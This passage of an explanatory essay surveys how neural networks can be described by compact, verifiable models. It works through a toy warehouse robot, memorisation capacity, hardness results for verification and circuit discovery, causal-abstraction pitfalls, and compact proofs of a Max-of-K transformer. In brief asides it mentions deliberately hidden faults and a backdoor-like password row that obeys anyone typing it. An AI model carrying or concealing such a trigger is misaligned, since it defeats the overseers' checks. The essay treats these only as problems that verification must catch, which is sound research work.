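We can extend the sound model to cover more situations. The robot stops if there is an obstacle or the battery is low, unless all four flags are on. If all four are on, it does the opposite of what the two-condition rule predicts. Together these statements determine what the robot does in 784 situations, using the same six readings as the six-condition rule. They make no prediction for the other 240, which have no obstacle, a good battery and at least one flag off. The robot goes in 232 of these and stops in eight, so keeping the model sound means giving up 232 correct predictions to avoid eight wrong ones.

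That is a poor trade-off for predicting what the robot will probably do next, but a good one for guaranteeing that it won't hit anybody, since the open cases at least show where the guarantee ends.

ARC thinks requiring soundness becomes impractical for large networks. A proof has to allow for every way the parts of a network could interact, including accidental ones, and each of these possibilities weakens the conclusion. Experiments with short proofs about small networks have measured this effect. ARC prefers what it calls heuristic explanations, which assume there is no further structure unless somebody has pointed some out. Suppose one unit in an image network detects curves and feeds another that does the same. A proof about the second unit would have to rule out a third unit that cancels the signal, whereas a heuristic explanation assumes there is no such unit until somebody finds one.

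The conclusion of a heuristic explanation can therefore change. Before anyone noticed the robot's flags, a reasonable heuristic explanation would have led to the conclusion that the robot stops at obstacles. ARC hopes to make such conclusions reliable by searching thoroughly for structure. This is sensible, but their reliability then depends on the search, and deliberately hidden faults are the hardest for it to find.

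### Models that open in layers

Weld and Bansal saw that a reader of a simplified model can't tell whether it leaves out something important. They imagined a system that gives a short explanation first and then answers follow-up questions, perhaps with a more detailed model of a small set of cases, such as female patients over 50. In one of their examples, a network correctly labels a picture as a fish, but the explanation suggests that it relies on the background. The user looks at the training pictures that most influenced the result, then removes the background from the original picture and runs the network again.

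The robot's rules form layers of this kind, with the two-condition rule at the top, the flags below it, and the eight odd stops at the bottom. Most readers will usually need only the top layer. *Tradeoffs in complexity, abstraction, and generality* (2022), an essay by the London AI company Conjecture, similarly advises starting with something simple and concrete and adding complexity when needed.

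Layers make a model quicker to read but not shorter, and someone still has to find, check and maintain all 86 conditions. The reader also has to know when to open the next layer. Weld and Bansal would let users continue until they are satisfied, but their own survey cites experiments that give reasons to distrust satisfaction. People preferred explanations with a single cause even when a more complicated one was more likely, and merely explaining a claim made them more inclined to believe it. A reader could easily be satisfied with "stop if and only if obstacle or battery low" and not open the next layer.

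As a simple precaution, each layer can mark its exceptions, as in "stop if and only if obstacle or battery low, except when all four flags are on and in eight listed cases". This makes the top layer longer, but the reader knows what is missing.

Work since then has made layering more precise. Gauderis and colleagues define mathematically what it means to break part of a network into simpler parts without changing what the whole does, so that each level can be traced back to the original. They also note that smaller parts need more connections between them, and a reader can lose track of these. Rosas proposes that a learning system should move to a finer level as soon as its remaining learning error is about as small as the error caused by merging. This rule is for machines, and a human reader rarely knows the size of either error.

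### Many local models instead of one

Another approach is to explain one decision at a time instead of using a single model for the whole system. *Unpacking black-box models* (Zewe, 2022) reports that researchers turned to these local explanations because attempts to imitate a whole neural network with a transparent model usually failed. Mathematically, Weld and Bansal explain, this means fixing some of the variables, which leaves a simpler function of the rest. If that function is still too complex, a program can approximate it. LIME, a well-known example from 2016, makes many variations of an input, runs the network on each, and fits a simple model to the results, giving the most weight to the variations closest to the original input.

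The resulting models are short but give no overview, so readers infer one themselves. A reader might conclude the rule about words more positive than "memorable" from a single film review, but it was wrong almost 97% of the time. Zhou and colleagues recommend writing such generalisations as explicit rules and testing them on a whole dataset. They also found that the more a rule covers, the harder it is to keep it both correct and precise.

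Local models can be sound. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) looks for a small set of input features that guarantees a network's output however the other features vary within a set range. For the robot, "obstacle" and "first flag off" together guarantee a stop, so the other eight readings don't matter. To keep this manageable for larger networks, *FAME* calculates bounds on the network's output rather than exact values. The bounds can be too cautious, in which case the set may include unnecessary features, so *FAME* also estimates how far the set is from the smallest possible one.

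Covering many situations can take many local rules, even when each rule is perfect. Covering every stop for an obstacle or a low battery takes eight rules like the one above, one for each combination of a cause and a flag that is off. Three more rules cover the situations with all four flags on. Together, these eleven rules have 32 conditions and settle the same 784 situations as the sound model with six readings. Each rule is easier to read than the sound model, but a person who has read all eleven may still not see that the flags reverse the robot's behaviour.

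### Partial models with a stated scope

A model can also be openly incomplete. In *Accountable partial understanding*, the security researcher Josiah Dykstra argues that nobody fully understands large software systems, and that AI agents which write and approve software make this worse. He wants organisations to manage the limits of their understanding. He writes about security, but his six conditions also apply to any model that covers only part of a system.

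The sound statement about obstacles illustrates the requirements. Its scope and assumptions must be explicit, namely that it covers 480 situations and assumes the table correctly records what the robot does. Other people must be able to inspect the evidence, which here is a check of 480 rows that anyone can repeat. A named person or role must be responsible for the claim. The remaining unknowns must be visible, which means recording the other 544 situations and noting that 32 of them have an obstacle. People must be able to act on the statement, for example by halting the robot whenever all four flags come on. Finally, somebody must keep the statement up to date.

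The last condition matters even when the statement stays true. After the electrician's visit, the robot still stops in all 480 situations, so the model is as accurate as before. But it is much less adequate, because the 32 dangerous situations can now occur.

This approach gives up comprehensiveness and requires a good deal of upkeep. Dykstra proposes testing the upkeep by changing something, such as a software component or an agent's permissions, and timing how long the organisation takes to notice which claims no longer hold. He presents his proposal as a framework rather than a finished method, and he accepts that any list of unknowns will be incomplete. He also leaves open who should combine the partial models that different people hold. For example, an engineer may know that the flags reverse the robot's behaviour, and an electrician may know that the new wiring lets them all come on.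 Unless somebody combines these facts, neither will know that the robot can now drive at an obstacle.

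## Mathematical limits on finding small models of large systems

The warehouse robot has a short model because we designed the example to have one. Nobody specifies a trained network's behaviour in advance, so it may have no short model. Even if one exists, finding it could take more computation than is practical. A second model may also fit the network just as well but describe its workings differently.

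### Most behaviours have no short description

A robot with ten yes-or-no sensors can face 1,024 different situations. If it either stops or goes in each one, there are 2¹⁰²⁴ possible robots, and listing one robot's actions takes 1,024 bits. There are fewer than 2¹⁰¹⁴ descriptions shorter than 1,014 bits, and each can describe only one robot exactly. Fewer than one robot in 1,000 therefore has an exact description more than ten bits shorter than the list.

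This counting argument works for any language we choose before seeing the robot. Giving "all four flags on" its own word makes some robots easier to describe, but the number of short descriptions stays the same. Allowing a few mistakes doesn't help much either, since describing a typical robot still takes about 950 bits if the model may get ten of the 1,024 actions wrong. If it may get a tenth of them wrong, the description takes about 550 bits.

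The robot in our example needs only 110 bits, including its eight exceptions, which makes it extremely unusual among all possible robots. It is unusual because it has a purpose, to avoid obstacles and save its battery. Trained networks aren't random choices either. They learn from data full of regularities, and a network that learned none of them would be useless on new inputs. So the counting argument shows that we can't take a short model for granted, but we can't use it to determine whether a particular network has one.

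*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) takes the hopeful view that networks contain explanations which people can extract and understand. But it acknowledges that research on networks' internal computations can succeed only if a conjecture it calls the Principle of Explanatory Optimism is true.

### Facts that cannot be compressed

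A firmer lower limit applies to networks that store many unrelated facts. Suppose a network can give the randomly chosen birthdays of a million invented people, numbered from one to a million. Each date contains about 8.5 bits, so the list contains about 8.5 million bits, or about a megabyte. Anyone with a complete description of the network could use it to work out every birthday. The description therefore stores the list, and no method can, on average, store random dates in fewer bits than they contain. In general, a network that stores N bits of unrelated facts has no complete description appreciably shorter than N bits.

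Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how large N can be. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on strings of 64 symbols chosen at random from a set of 2,048. Each symbol carries 11 bits, so each string carries 704. Nothing in one string helps to predict another, so a network can beat chance only by storing the strings. As the number of strings grew, the amount a network stored rose and then levelled off. The ceiling was roughly proportional to the number of parameters (the weights and other numbers that training adjusts), at about 3.6 bits per parameter. Using 32 bits for each parameter instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits. The true capacity may be higher, because training may not have found the best way to store the strings.

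At 3.6 bits per parameter, a network with 8 billion parameters can hold 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 GB. The network takes up about 32 GB on disk. If unrelated facts filled its capacity, a complete description would take at least 3.6 GB, which is about a ninth of the file's size and as long as 3,600 books of a million characters each.

Other measurements give lower figures. In 2024 Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li estimated about 2 bits per parameter from networks trained on invented facts, which would mean 2 GB for the same network. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) treats 2 to 4 bits as the plausible range. But *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) applied Morris and colleagues' procedure to its own family of transformers and found only 0.78 bits, or about 0.8 GB. The figure depends on the network and the training. Applying Morris and colleagues' figure to this network is also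 an extrapolation, because they measured it on networks with at most 20 million parameters.

These figures don't show how far we could compress a real language model. An 8-billion-parameter network may learn from about 7 TB of text, nearly 2,000 times more than it can store. Morris and colleagues found that networks trained on ordinary text memorise individual passages until their capacity is full, and then rely more on general patterns. A real network therefore contains a mixture of facts and patterns, and the patterns are the part that might have a short description.

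A reader may not need the facts that a system stores in order to understand it. A program that looks up birthdays can consist of a few lines of code and a table with a million rows, and a person can understand it by reading the code and learning what kind of data the table contains. A model that leaves out the rows is less comprehensive, because it can't give anybody's birthday. This approach also requires the network to keep its facts separate from its procedures, and it is safe only if no single row matters much. For example, a reader would need to see a row that made the system obey anybody who typed a certain password.

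### Would a proof need 175 gigabytes?

The size of a network also affects the length of any theorem about it. In *What could a solution to the alignment problem look like?* (2022), Jan Leike, then a researcher at OpenAI, imagined a long-term solution in which people prove that an AI system is "fully aligned", meaning that it acts as people want. The theorem has to include the system, and a network as large as GPT-3, OpenAI's language model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters. Leike estimated that the theorem would take up at least 175 GB, which allows one byte per parameter. The proof would also have to cover about 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible inputs.

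One reader replied that Leike was assuming GPT-3 needs all of its parameters. Given the right starting point and training data, a much smaller network might have the same capabilities, and we could then describe it and prove things about it more briefly.

A network's parameter count doesn't set a lower limit on the size of an equivalent model, since a large network can behave simply. But if the facts stored in GPT-3 filled its capacity, a smaller equivalent that kept them all would need about 79 GB at 3.6 bits per parameter, or about 44 GB at 2 bits per parameter.

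A proof about a smaller network substituted for GPT-3 doesn't apply to GPT-3 unless someone also proves that the two behave alike in the relevant respects, and that second theorem includes all of GPT-3's parameters. Developers could avoid needing the second proof by releasing the smaller network instead.

An ordinary computer can store 175 GB, and a long theorem doesn't always need a long proof. Leike himself suggested that people might first understand every neuron in the network and then use this knowledge to write a much more compact proof. If so, a compact model would be a step towards verifying the network as well as help people understand it.

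### Searching for the shortest model

The length of the shortest program that prints a string is called its Kolmogorov complexity. No program can compute this for every string. Suppose there were such a program, K. We could then write another program that goes through all strings in order, uses K to find the complexity of each, and prints the first one whose complexity is above a billion bits. The new program consists of K and a few extra lines, so it is shorter than a billion bits. (If K is itself very long, we can pick a larger number.) But it prints a string that no program of that length can print, so K can't exist.

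We can still find short models of a network despite this result, but no general method can always tell us whether a model is the shortest possible. A long search that finds nothing better therefore doesn't prove that nothing better exists. This limitation disappears if we restrict the language enough. For example, a rule made of conditions on ten sensors always gives an answer, so a program can try every rule with one condition, then every rule with two, and so on until it finds one that fits, though the search may take too long to be practical.

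Checking every possible model quickly becomes too slow as the number of states grows. Suppose we have logs of a robot that reacts to two kinds of event and has two speeds, and we want an automaton that agrees with the logs. Each state needs a speed and a next state for each event, so there are about a million possible automata with four states and about 10²³ with ten.

E. Mark Gold proved in 1978 that finding the smallest automaton that agrees with given data is NP-hard, meaning that it is at least as hard as every problem in the class NP. These are the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Checking whether an automaton agrees with the data is quick in this sense. Nobody has found a method that solves any NP-hard problem quickly in every case, and most computer scientists believe there isn't one.

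Gold's result applies to a fixed set of logs. With a trained network, we can choose the inputs ourselves. Dana Angluin's learning algorithm uses chosen inputs to find the smallest automaton efficiently, provided we can also check whether each guess is right and supply an input where a wrong guess fails. Part of the difficulty also comes from requiring the smallest automaton. An automaton with a separate branch for every log is easy to construct, but it is about as large as the logs.

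### Checking a model against a network

It can be hard to check a guess when the system is a neural network. Many networks use units called ReLUs, which pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero, so each unit is either on or off for a given input. If we fix which units are on, the calculation is linear and a computer can usually check a property quickly. But n units can have up to 2ⁿ on-off patterns. The twenty-unit network that controls our robot has at most about a million. A network of 300 units could have about 2 × 10⁹⁰, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Engineers who verify conventional systems face the same kind of growth, which they call state explosion.

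Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete, which limits even cleverer methods that might not have to look at every pattern. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network that has an input that breaks the property exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A method that could quickly verify every network could therefore also quickly solve every such puzzle.

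This matters for compact models because proving that one is sound is a verification problem. Proving that the robot's statement about obstacles is sound takes only 480 checks. For a network with 300 units and many more inputs, we may be able to check only a sample of inputs, which lets us estimate the model's fidelity but not prove its soundness.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) reports more generally that deciding whether a network always has some non-trivial alignment property is NP-hard for networks that pass information only forwards. For systems that can carry out any computation, given unlimited time and memory, no program can decide this in every case. This follows from Rice's theorem, which says that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. Agarwal concludes that nobody can formally certify alignment over an unlimited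 range of inputs, and examines which weaker guarantees are still possible.

These results show that any method will fail on some networks, but not that those include the networks people actually train. SAT solvers routinely solve very large logic problems from industry, even though the general problem is NP-complete, because problems from real designs often have structure that makes them easier to solve. Trained networks may also have helpful structure, but we have to look for it in each kind of network. Rice's theorem similarly concerns methods that work for every program. It doesn't prevent us from proving something about a particular program, especially if its developers wrote it with the proof in mind.

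### Finding circuits inside a network

Another way to look for a small model is to search inside the network for a circuit, a group of connected units that reproduces some of the network's behaviour on its own. Researchers hope that a large network handles each task with a small circuit, which people can then study. The search is large even for a computer, because a network with 1,000 units contains about 2.6 × 10²³ groups of ten.

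In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) worked out how hard many versions of this search are for multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks that also form part of transformers. Below, "fast" means the time needed grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

| Task | On given inputs | On all possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
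| Find a circuit, no larger than a set size, that gives the network's output | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a group of units, no larger than a set size, whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a circuit of any size, and one unit it can't do without | fast | unknown |
| Find units that respond strongly to one set of examples and weakly to another | fast | unknown |

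The two entries in the first row differ because a circuit is harder to check on all inputs than on one. We can check one input by running the circuit once, but to check all inputs we have to show that none of them gives a wrong output, which can itself be a hard problem. Σ₂ᵖ is the class of problems where both finding a solution and checking it can be hard in this way. We can translate the search for a circuit that works on one input into a logic puzzle and give it to a SAT solver, but this probably won't work efficiently when the circuit has to be right on all inputs.

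Adolfi and colleagues also found that the search for a small circuit stays hard even when the network has few layers and small weights. Accepting an approximate answer doesn't help much. Unless the usual assumptions in this area of mathematics are wrong, no fast method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of units of the smallest, or get as close to it in percentage terms as we like. Counting the circuits is also hard, so we can't easily tell whether there are enough that a random search would probably find one.

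A less ambitious search is fast. We can start with the whole network and remove one unit at a time until the output changes, and then put the last unit back. The remaining circuit gives the right output, and at least one of its units is necessary. Adolfi and colleagues call it quasi-minimal, because the other units may be superfluous. Automated circuit discovery, a widely used method from 2023, removes components whose absence makes little difference, so it is good at finding quasi-minimal circuits. Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why it sometimes produces interesting results. But the circuits may be larger than necessary, and they may fail on inputs that nobody tested. For example, if the robot's four flags are never all on at once during the search, we may remove the units that detect this combination.

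Some questions about redundancy are also manageable. If an engineer suspects that any of twenty units might take over when another fails, a computer can test all of the about one million combinations of removals. The running time depends mainly on the number of suspected units rather than on the size of the network.

Adolfi and colleagues accept that trained networks might have internal structure that makes the hard searches easier, but think the evidence so far is against it. They point out that existing methods often produce circuits that are unfaithful, too large or inconsistent with each other. This fits their theory but is weak evidence that searching trained networks is hard in the mathematical sense, because the methods may not be very good yet.

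Their results also apply only to models made of the network's own units. The six-condition rule about the robot is a model of its behaviour, so people can write or test it without finding six corresponding units. A small circuit can also be hard to read.

### Several explanations for one network

Two models are interchangeable if they express the same thing in different words. For example, "stop if and only if there is an obstacle or the battery is low" is equivalent to "go if and only if there is no obstacle and the battery is fine." But two models can also predict the same actions while describing different processes inside the system.

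Suppose we ignore the robot's eight odd stops. One explanation is that the robot decides whether it has a reason to stop, and then a separate part reverses the decision when all four flags are on. Another is that it has two detectors and stops if either is active. The first detector is active when there is a reason to stop and the flags are not all on, and the second when the flags are all on and there is no reason to stop. Both explanations give the same action in every situation. But if the first explanation is right, an engineer can keep the robot from driving at obstacles by removing the part that reverses the decision. If the second explanation is right, there is no such part, and the engineer has to change the first detector.

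An explanation of this kind must include an algorithm and its location in the network. Researchers can find a circuit first and then interpret it, or think of an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Neither order guarantees a unique answer. In 2025 Méloux and colleagues showed that many algorithms can fit the same network, even when the test covers its internal states as well as its outputs.

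This test is based on causal abstraction, the idea that an algorithm explains a network if changes inside the network have the same effects as matching changes in the algorithm. Consider a network that receives two pairs of items and has to answer "yes" if both pairs contain equal items or both contain unequal ones, and "no" otherwise. For A, A, B, C, the answer is "no" because only the first pair is equal. One possible algorithm works out whether each pair is equal and then compares the results. To test it, we run the network on an input whose first pair is unequal and save the part of its internal state that is supposed to record this. We then run the network on A, A, B, C and insert the saved part. With the matching change, the algorithm treats both pairs as unequal and answers "yes". The network passes the test if it also switches to "yes".

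To run the test, we must know which part of the internal state to swap. Since the information may be spread over many units, researchers use an alignment map to convert the units' activity into new variables, some of which are supposed to match those of the algorithm. The simplest map uses individual units. A linear map can combine units by adding and subtracting multiples of their activity, while a non-linear map can be far more complicated.

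Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if we allow any reversible map, any algorithm that solves the task passes the test for any network that solves it. The proof requires four fairly weak conditions. The possible inputs must be countable, every layer must keep different inputs distinct, it must be possible to produce every output by setting a layer's activity, and the algorithm's steps must fit the order of the layers.

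The map can do this because each layer still contains enough information to identify the input. A sufficiently complicated map can match each input to the steps the algorithm would take, and to internal activity that produces the required output. This is like giving each of the robot's 1,024 possible inputs a code name and then writing a codebook that translates the names into the steps of any algorithm we liked, so that the explanation would come from the codebook rather than the robot.

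Sutter and colleagues also showed that such maps can be found in practice. They trained a small network on the task with four items. With linear maps, the network's match to the algorithm that compares both pairs became much worse in the third layer, while non-linear maps gave a close to perfect match in every layer. A non-linear map also passed over 80% of the tests on an untrained network with random weights. One algorithm, which copies the first item, did no better than about 50% with any map, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to their map not being powerful enough.

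The same problem appeared in language models with 31 to 410 million parameters. The models had to complete short stories in which one person gives something to another. If Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it away, the next word should be "Juana". The proposed algorithm tracks only the order in which the names occur. Only the two larger models learned the task, but powerful maps matched the algorithm to models of every size. The match was perfect for models with random weights.

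The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, and Sutter and colleagues say it amounts to an extreme form of overfitting. In the experiments, the trained maps still succeeded on examples that the researchers had not used for training, so testing on more data of the same kind isn't enough to rule out a false explanation.

Simpler maps gave more encouraging results. They began to work as the largest of these models learned the task, and after training even a linear map came close to a perfect match. This suggests that we should trust an explanation more if it needs only a simple map. We can account for this by including the map in the explanation's description length. A codebook with 1,024 entries would then make the explanation of the robot far longer than the robot's own table. However, we still have to decide how much extra length a better match is worth, and Sutter and colleagues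 see no principled way to do this. Researchers also never settled a similar debate about probes, which are small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity.

### Does restricting the map solve the problem?

Many researchers allow only linear maps because they assume that networks store information linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) gives this assumption some support. It reports that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that represents one of an algorithm's variables non-linearly, although small networks trained to repeat sequences have non-linear representations. The lack of examples in large models may be partly because researchers have mostly used linear methods to look for them.

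*Parasite Features* (2026) shows that linear maps can also mislead by combining causally unrelated features of a network into something that imitates the variable the researcher is looking for. In one example, the gender of a sentence's subject appears to control whether the verb is singular or plural. The simplest linear maps, which only rotate the network's activity, fail on some tasks where more flexible linear maps do better, but the flexible maps are more likely to find false connections. The paper still recommends trying them when simple maps fail, as long as researchers check carefully that the connections are real.

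*When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that a network and a simpler model can agree exactly under matching changes without showing us where in the network each of the simpler model's variables is. To locate them, we need an alignment that assigns a separate group of the network's variables to each variable of the simpler model.

How much this matters depends on what people want to do with the model. A supervisor who only needs to predict an unmodified robot can use either explanation of its flags, because both predict the same actions. An engineer who plans to remove the part that reverses decisions needs to know whether that part exists. The engineer can test this by disabling the suspected part in a test robot, turning on all four flags and putting an obstacle in front of the robot. If the robot still drives forward, the explanation was wrong or the engineer disabled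 the wrong part.

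## Experiments that use short proofs to measure understanding of small networks

A complicated enough translation can make a false explanation of a network pass researchers' usual tests. A stricter test is to use the explanation in a proof. If we know how a network works, we should be able to prove something about its accuracy without running it on every input, and a better explanation should allow a shorter proof or a stronger conclusion. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) tried this on networks small enough that the true accuracy could also be measured by running every input.

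### A network that finds the largest number

The network receives four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and has to output the largest. Given 12, 7, 50 and 30, it should output 50. The task is called Max-of-K, where K is the length of the sequence. With K = 4 there are 64⁴ possible sequences, or about 16.8 million. Running the network on every input became infeasible with longer sequences.

Gross and colleagues chose one of the simplest possible transformers. It has 8,320 parameters, one layer and one attention head, which sets how much weight each item in the input gets. It has none of the on-off ReLU units that make other networks hard to verify. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, each on 384,000 random sequences, less than 2.5% of all possible sequences. On average, the copies gave the right answer for 99.92% of all possible sequences.

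The researchers studied one copy in detail and then confirmed that the others work in much the same way. The attention head gives each number a score, which rises by about 1.24 each time the number increases by 1. It then converts the scores into shares of attention, with each extra 1.24 multiplying a number's share by about 3.4. So if a sequence contains 50 and 49, the 50 gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the 49, and if the next largest number is 30, the 50 gets practically all of it. The head then copies the numbers it attends to into the output, in proportion to their shares. Copying is unreliable for numbers up to about 6, but only about 0.01% of sequences contain nothing larger.

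### How to measure a proof

Gross and colleagues proved that each copy gives the right answer for at least a fraction b of all sequences. Each proof consists of a program that calculates b from the network's weights and a mathematical argument that b is never higher than the true accuracy, whatever the weights are. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program carries out, because the argument is short compared with the program's calculations. This measure ignores the work of finding the proof. They measured tightness by dividing b by the true accuracy.

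Some proofs require no understanding. A program can run the network on every sequence, which gives the exact accuracy, or do nothing and conclude that the accuracy is at least 0%. It can also stop partway. If the network has got half of all possible sequences right by then, its accuracy is at least 50%. An explanation is useful by this measure only if it gives a better bound than running the network would with the same number of operations.

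The program has to assume the worst about anything the explanation leaves out, so it gives those parts of the network whatever values would do the most harm. If the answer would still be right, the sequence counts towards b. Otherwise the program counts it as an error, even if the real network gets it right. Researchers often test explanations differently, by removing the parts of the network that the explanation treats as unimportant or replacing their activity with typical values.

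Measuring proof length closes a loophole in causal scrubbing, a test that randomises everything that is irrelevant according to an explanation. Someone can pass the test perfectly by giving the whole network as the explanation of itself, but that explanation saves no work in a proof, so the proof's length reveals the problem. Gross discussed the loophole with the podcast host Daniel Filan in March 2025, in *Jason Gross on Compact Proofs and Interpretability*.

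The Max-of-K proofs treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact, so Hatfield-Dodds's objection about numerical bugs applies to them. Gross and colleagues expect that existing methods could close this gap, but they left that for later work.

### From 140 trillion operations to two million

Running the network on every sequence takes about 140 trillion operations. The first big reduction comes from noticing that the network gets the right answer by attending to a single number. The other numbers only interfere, and because attention takes a weighted average, a mixture of them can't interfere more than the worst one repeated.

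Instead of checking the sequence 12, 7, 50, 30, the program can therefore check simpler sequences such as 12, 12, 50, 30 and 7, 7, 50, 30. If the network gets all the simpler versions right, it gets the original right too. These versions contain at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other), so the number of cases grows only with the cube of the vocabulary size, which is 64 here. This proof takes about 34 million operations, about four million times fewer than running the network on every sequence, and it proves an average accuracy of 95.3%.

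The saving is much greater for longer sequences. With K = 20, running the network on every sequence would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3. Gross and colleagues used the same kind of proof to establish an average accuracy of 88.4% in less than two minutes.

To shorten the proof further, the program has to use the fact that attention rises with size. If the largest number is well above the others, the others get so little attention that their exact values hardly matter. The program can then treat them as a group and use the worst case for their contribution. This typically requires a gap of one to five steps between the largest number and the next largest. If the gap is too small, the program counts the sequence as an error, which happened for about 6.9% of sequences in the network the researchers studied in detail. This proof takes about two million operations, and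 the bound falls to 70.2%.

Even that bound depends on a trick for combining worst cases. Suppose two parts of the network affect the output. One contributes +5 when the largest number is 50 and −5 when it is 51, and the other does the opposite, so together they always contribute zero. A program that finds the worst value of each part separately adds −5 and −5 to get −10, a total that can't occur. The trick is to move what the parts have in common from one to the other before looking for the worst case. Without it, the bound is only 34.9%.

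A last group of proofs simplifies the attention scores. The network effectively has a table of 64 × 64 scores, one for each pair of a last number and a number it might attend to. Almost everything in this table follows one pattern, in which larger numbers get higher scores regardless of the last number. The program can use this pattern in place of the table and bound the difference between the two.

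| Proof | Operations | Numbers left unexplained | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run every sequence | 140 trillion | 1 billion | 99.9% |
| Check sequences with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Group the smaller numbers | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| Group them without the trick for worst cases | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
| Replace the attention scores with one pattern | 4 million | 4,000 | 67.5% |
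| The same, with a cheaper limit on the remainder | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

The rows show averages over all 151 networks, with counts rounded to powers of two. Gross and colleagues tried 102 kinds of proof, most of them variations on those in the last four rows. The last two proofs are no shorter than the third, partly because the researchers found no way to handle the copying step with less computation.

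### Does a short proof require understanding?

The table's third column gives the paper's measure of what a proof leaves unexplained. This is how many numbers someone would still have to look up to know the network's behaviour, if the explanation's claims about its structure were correct. With no explanation, they would have to look up 64 output scores for each of 16.8 million sequences, or about a billion numbers. Proofs that left fewer numbers unexplained tended to be shorter.

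This relationship is partly true by definition, because the measure counts things that the program has to go through one by one, which takes operations. The researchers' failure to shorten the part of the proof about copying is more informative, because they also did not understand how the network's matrices produce the copying. Gross told Filan that in later projects, whenever he could not shorten a proof, he looked closer and found something he had only thought he understood. That is one researcher's experience, but it fits the idea that proof length measures understanding.

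A proof can also teach us something about the network. One version of the proof replaced the direct effect of the last number on the output with its average over all possible last numbers. The bound hardly changed, so this effect must be nearly the same whatever the last number is. But Gross and colleagues acknowledge that their proofs led to no qualitatively new insights, and they understood the main algorithm before they proved anything.

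Tighter bounds also indicate more faithful explanations. The attention scores follow the single pattern more closely in some of the 151 copies than in others, so the same explanation describes those copies more accurately. Proofs of the same length gave tighter bounds for those copies. For the kind of proof with the clearest trend, this difference accounted for 41% of the variation in tightness. In tests with longer sequences or a larger vocabulary, it accounted for between 22% and 42%, so the tightness of a bound is only a rough measure of how faithful an explanation is.

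Across all the kinds of proof together, the relationship reverses. Proofs that use more understanding have worse bounds because they also compress the network more, and compression usually loses information. A loose bound is therefore a sign of a poor explanation only if other proofs of about the same length have tighter bounds.

### Small errors that add up

The bound falls from 67.5% to 31.6% in the last two rows because of the remainder, the part of the attention scores that the main pattern leaves out. The remainder looks like random noise and does almost no harm in the real network, but this is hard to prove.

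The network calculates attention scores by multiplying four matrices together and then dividing by about 5.7. Before the division, a number's score rises by about 7 for each step in size. In the network that Gross and colleagues studied in detail, the remainder changes the difference between two scores by less than 1.85, so it can't make the network prefer a smaller number. To find this out, however, the program has to multiply the matrices in full and look at every entry. Cheaper methods give much larger limits:

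| How the program limits the remainder | Largest possible change | Lead the largest number needs |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply the matrices and look at every entry | 1.85 | 1 step |
| Multiply the matrices and measure the result's greatest overall effect | 10.7 | 2 steps |
| Measure each matrix's greatest effect separately and multiply the four results | 43 | 7 steps |
| Use a cheaper, cruder measure for each matrix | 2,732 | nearly 400 steps |

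The last limit is useless because no two numbers in the task are more than 63 steps apart. A better method that also avoids multiplying the matrices gives a limit of 97, or a lead of roughly 14 steps. Fewer than 40% of random sequences have a lead that large, which helps explain why the proved accuracy drops so far.

The problem gets worse with more layers. For example, a network might have 100 units in each layer, with every connection weighted +0.1 or −0.1 in no particular order. If each unit in the first layer is wrong by 0.001, each unit in the next layer adds up 100 errors of 0.0001. If their signs are random, these errors mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 0.001 again. A proof that handles one layer at a time has to allow for all 100 errors having the same sign, which gives 0.01. After four such steps, the typical error is still about 0.001, but the worst case is 10.

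If the network only multiplied and added, the program could combine the layers into one matrix and verify that the errors cancel. With ReLU units between the layers, it would also have to account for which units are on. Gross told Filan that this can take as much computation as running the network on every input.

Gross and colleagues call these errors structureless and suspect that there is often no short reason why they cancel. If so, a network could have a compact model that is almost always right, even though every proof of this is long. The compact model would still help people predict the network, but they would have to test it to know how far to trust it.

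### Sums on a clock and symmetries of a square

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Researchers often study small networks that do this kind of sum, called modular addition. The networks represent numbers as angles, like the positions of a clock's hand, and combine the angles to find the answer. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip et al., 2024) points out that earlier studies had not explained how the networks' ReLU units contribute to this computation. One of those studies had described the units' output by running them on all inputs, which is no more compact than listing the results.

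Yip and colleagues found that the units estimate the area under a curve. We can estimate this area by adding up narrow boxes drawn under the curve, and each unit acts as one box. The curve repeats after a full circle, so its area over one full circle is the same wherever we start measuring. The calculation therefore looks the same for every possible answer, except that the units swap roles. This means a proof doesn't need to go through the answers separately, and mainly has to show that one area is greater than zero.

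The length of the resulting proof is roughly the number of parameters in this part of the network plus the number of inputs, whereas running this part on every input takes roughly the product of the two. With 10,000 of each, the proof would take about 20,000 steps instead of 100 million.

However, the bounds were fairly loose. Some boxes are slightly too big and others slightly too small, and in the trained network these errors mostly cancel. Gross told Filan that he and his colleagues know where the network places its boxes but not why this placement works as well as it does. The proof therefore has to allow for the errors adding up.

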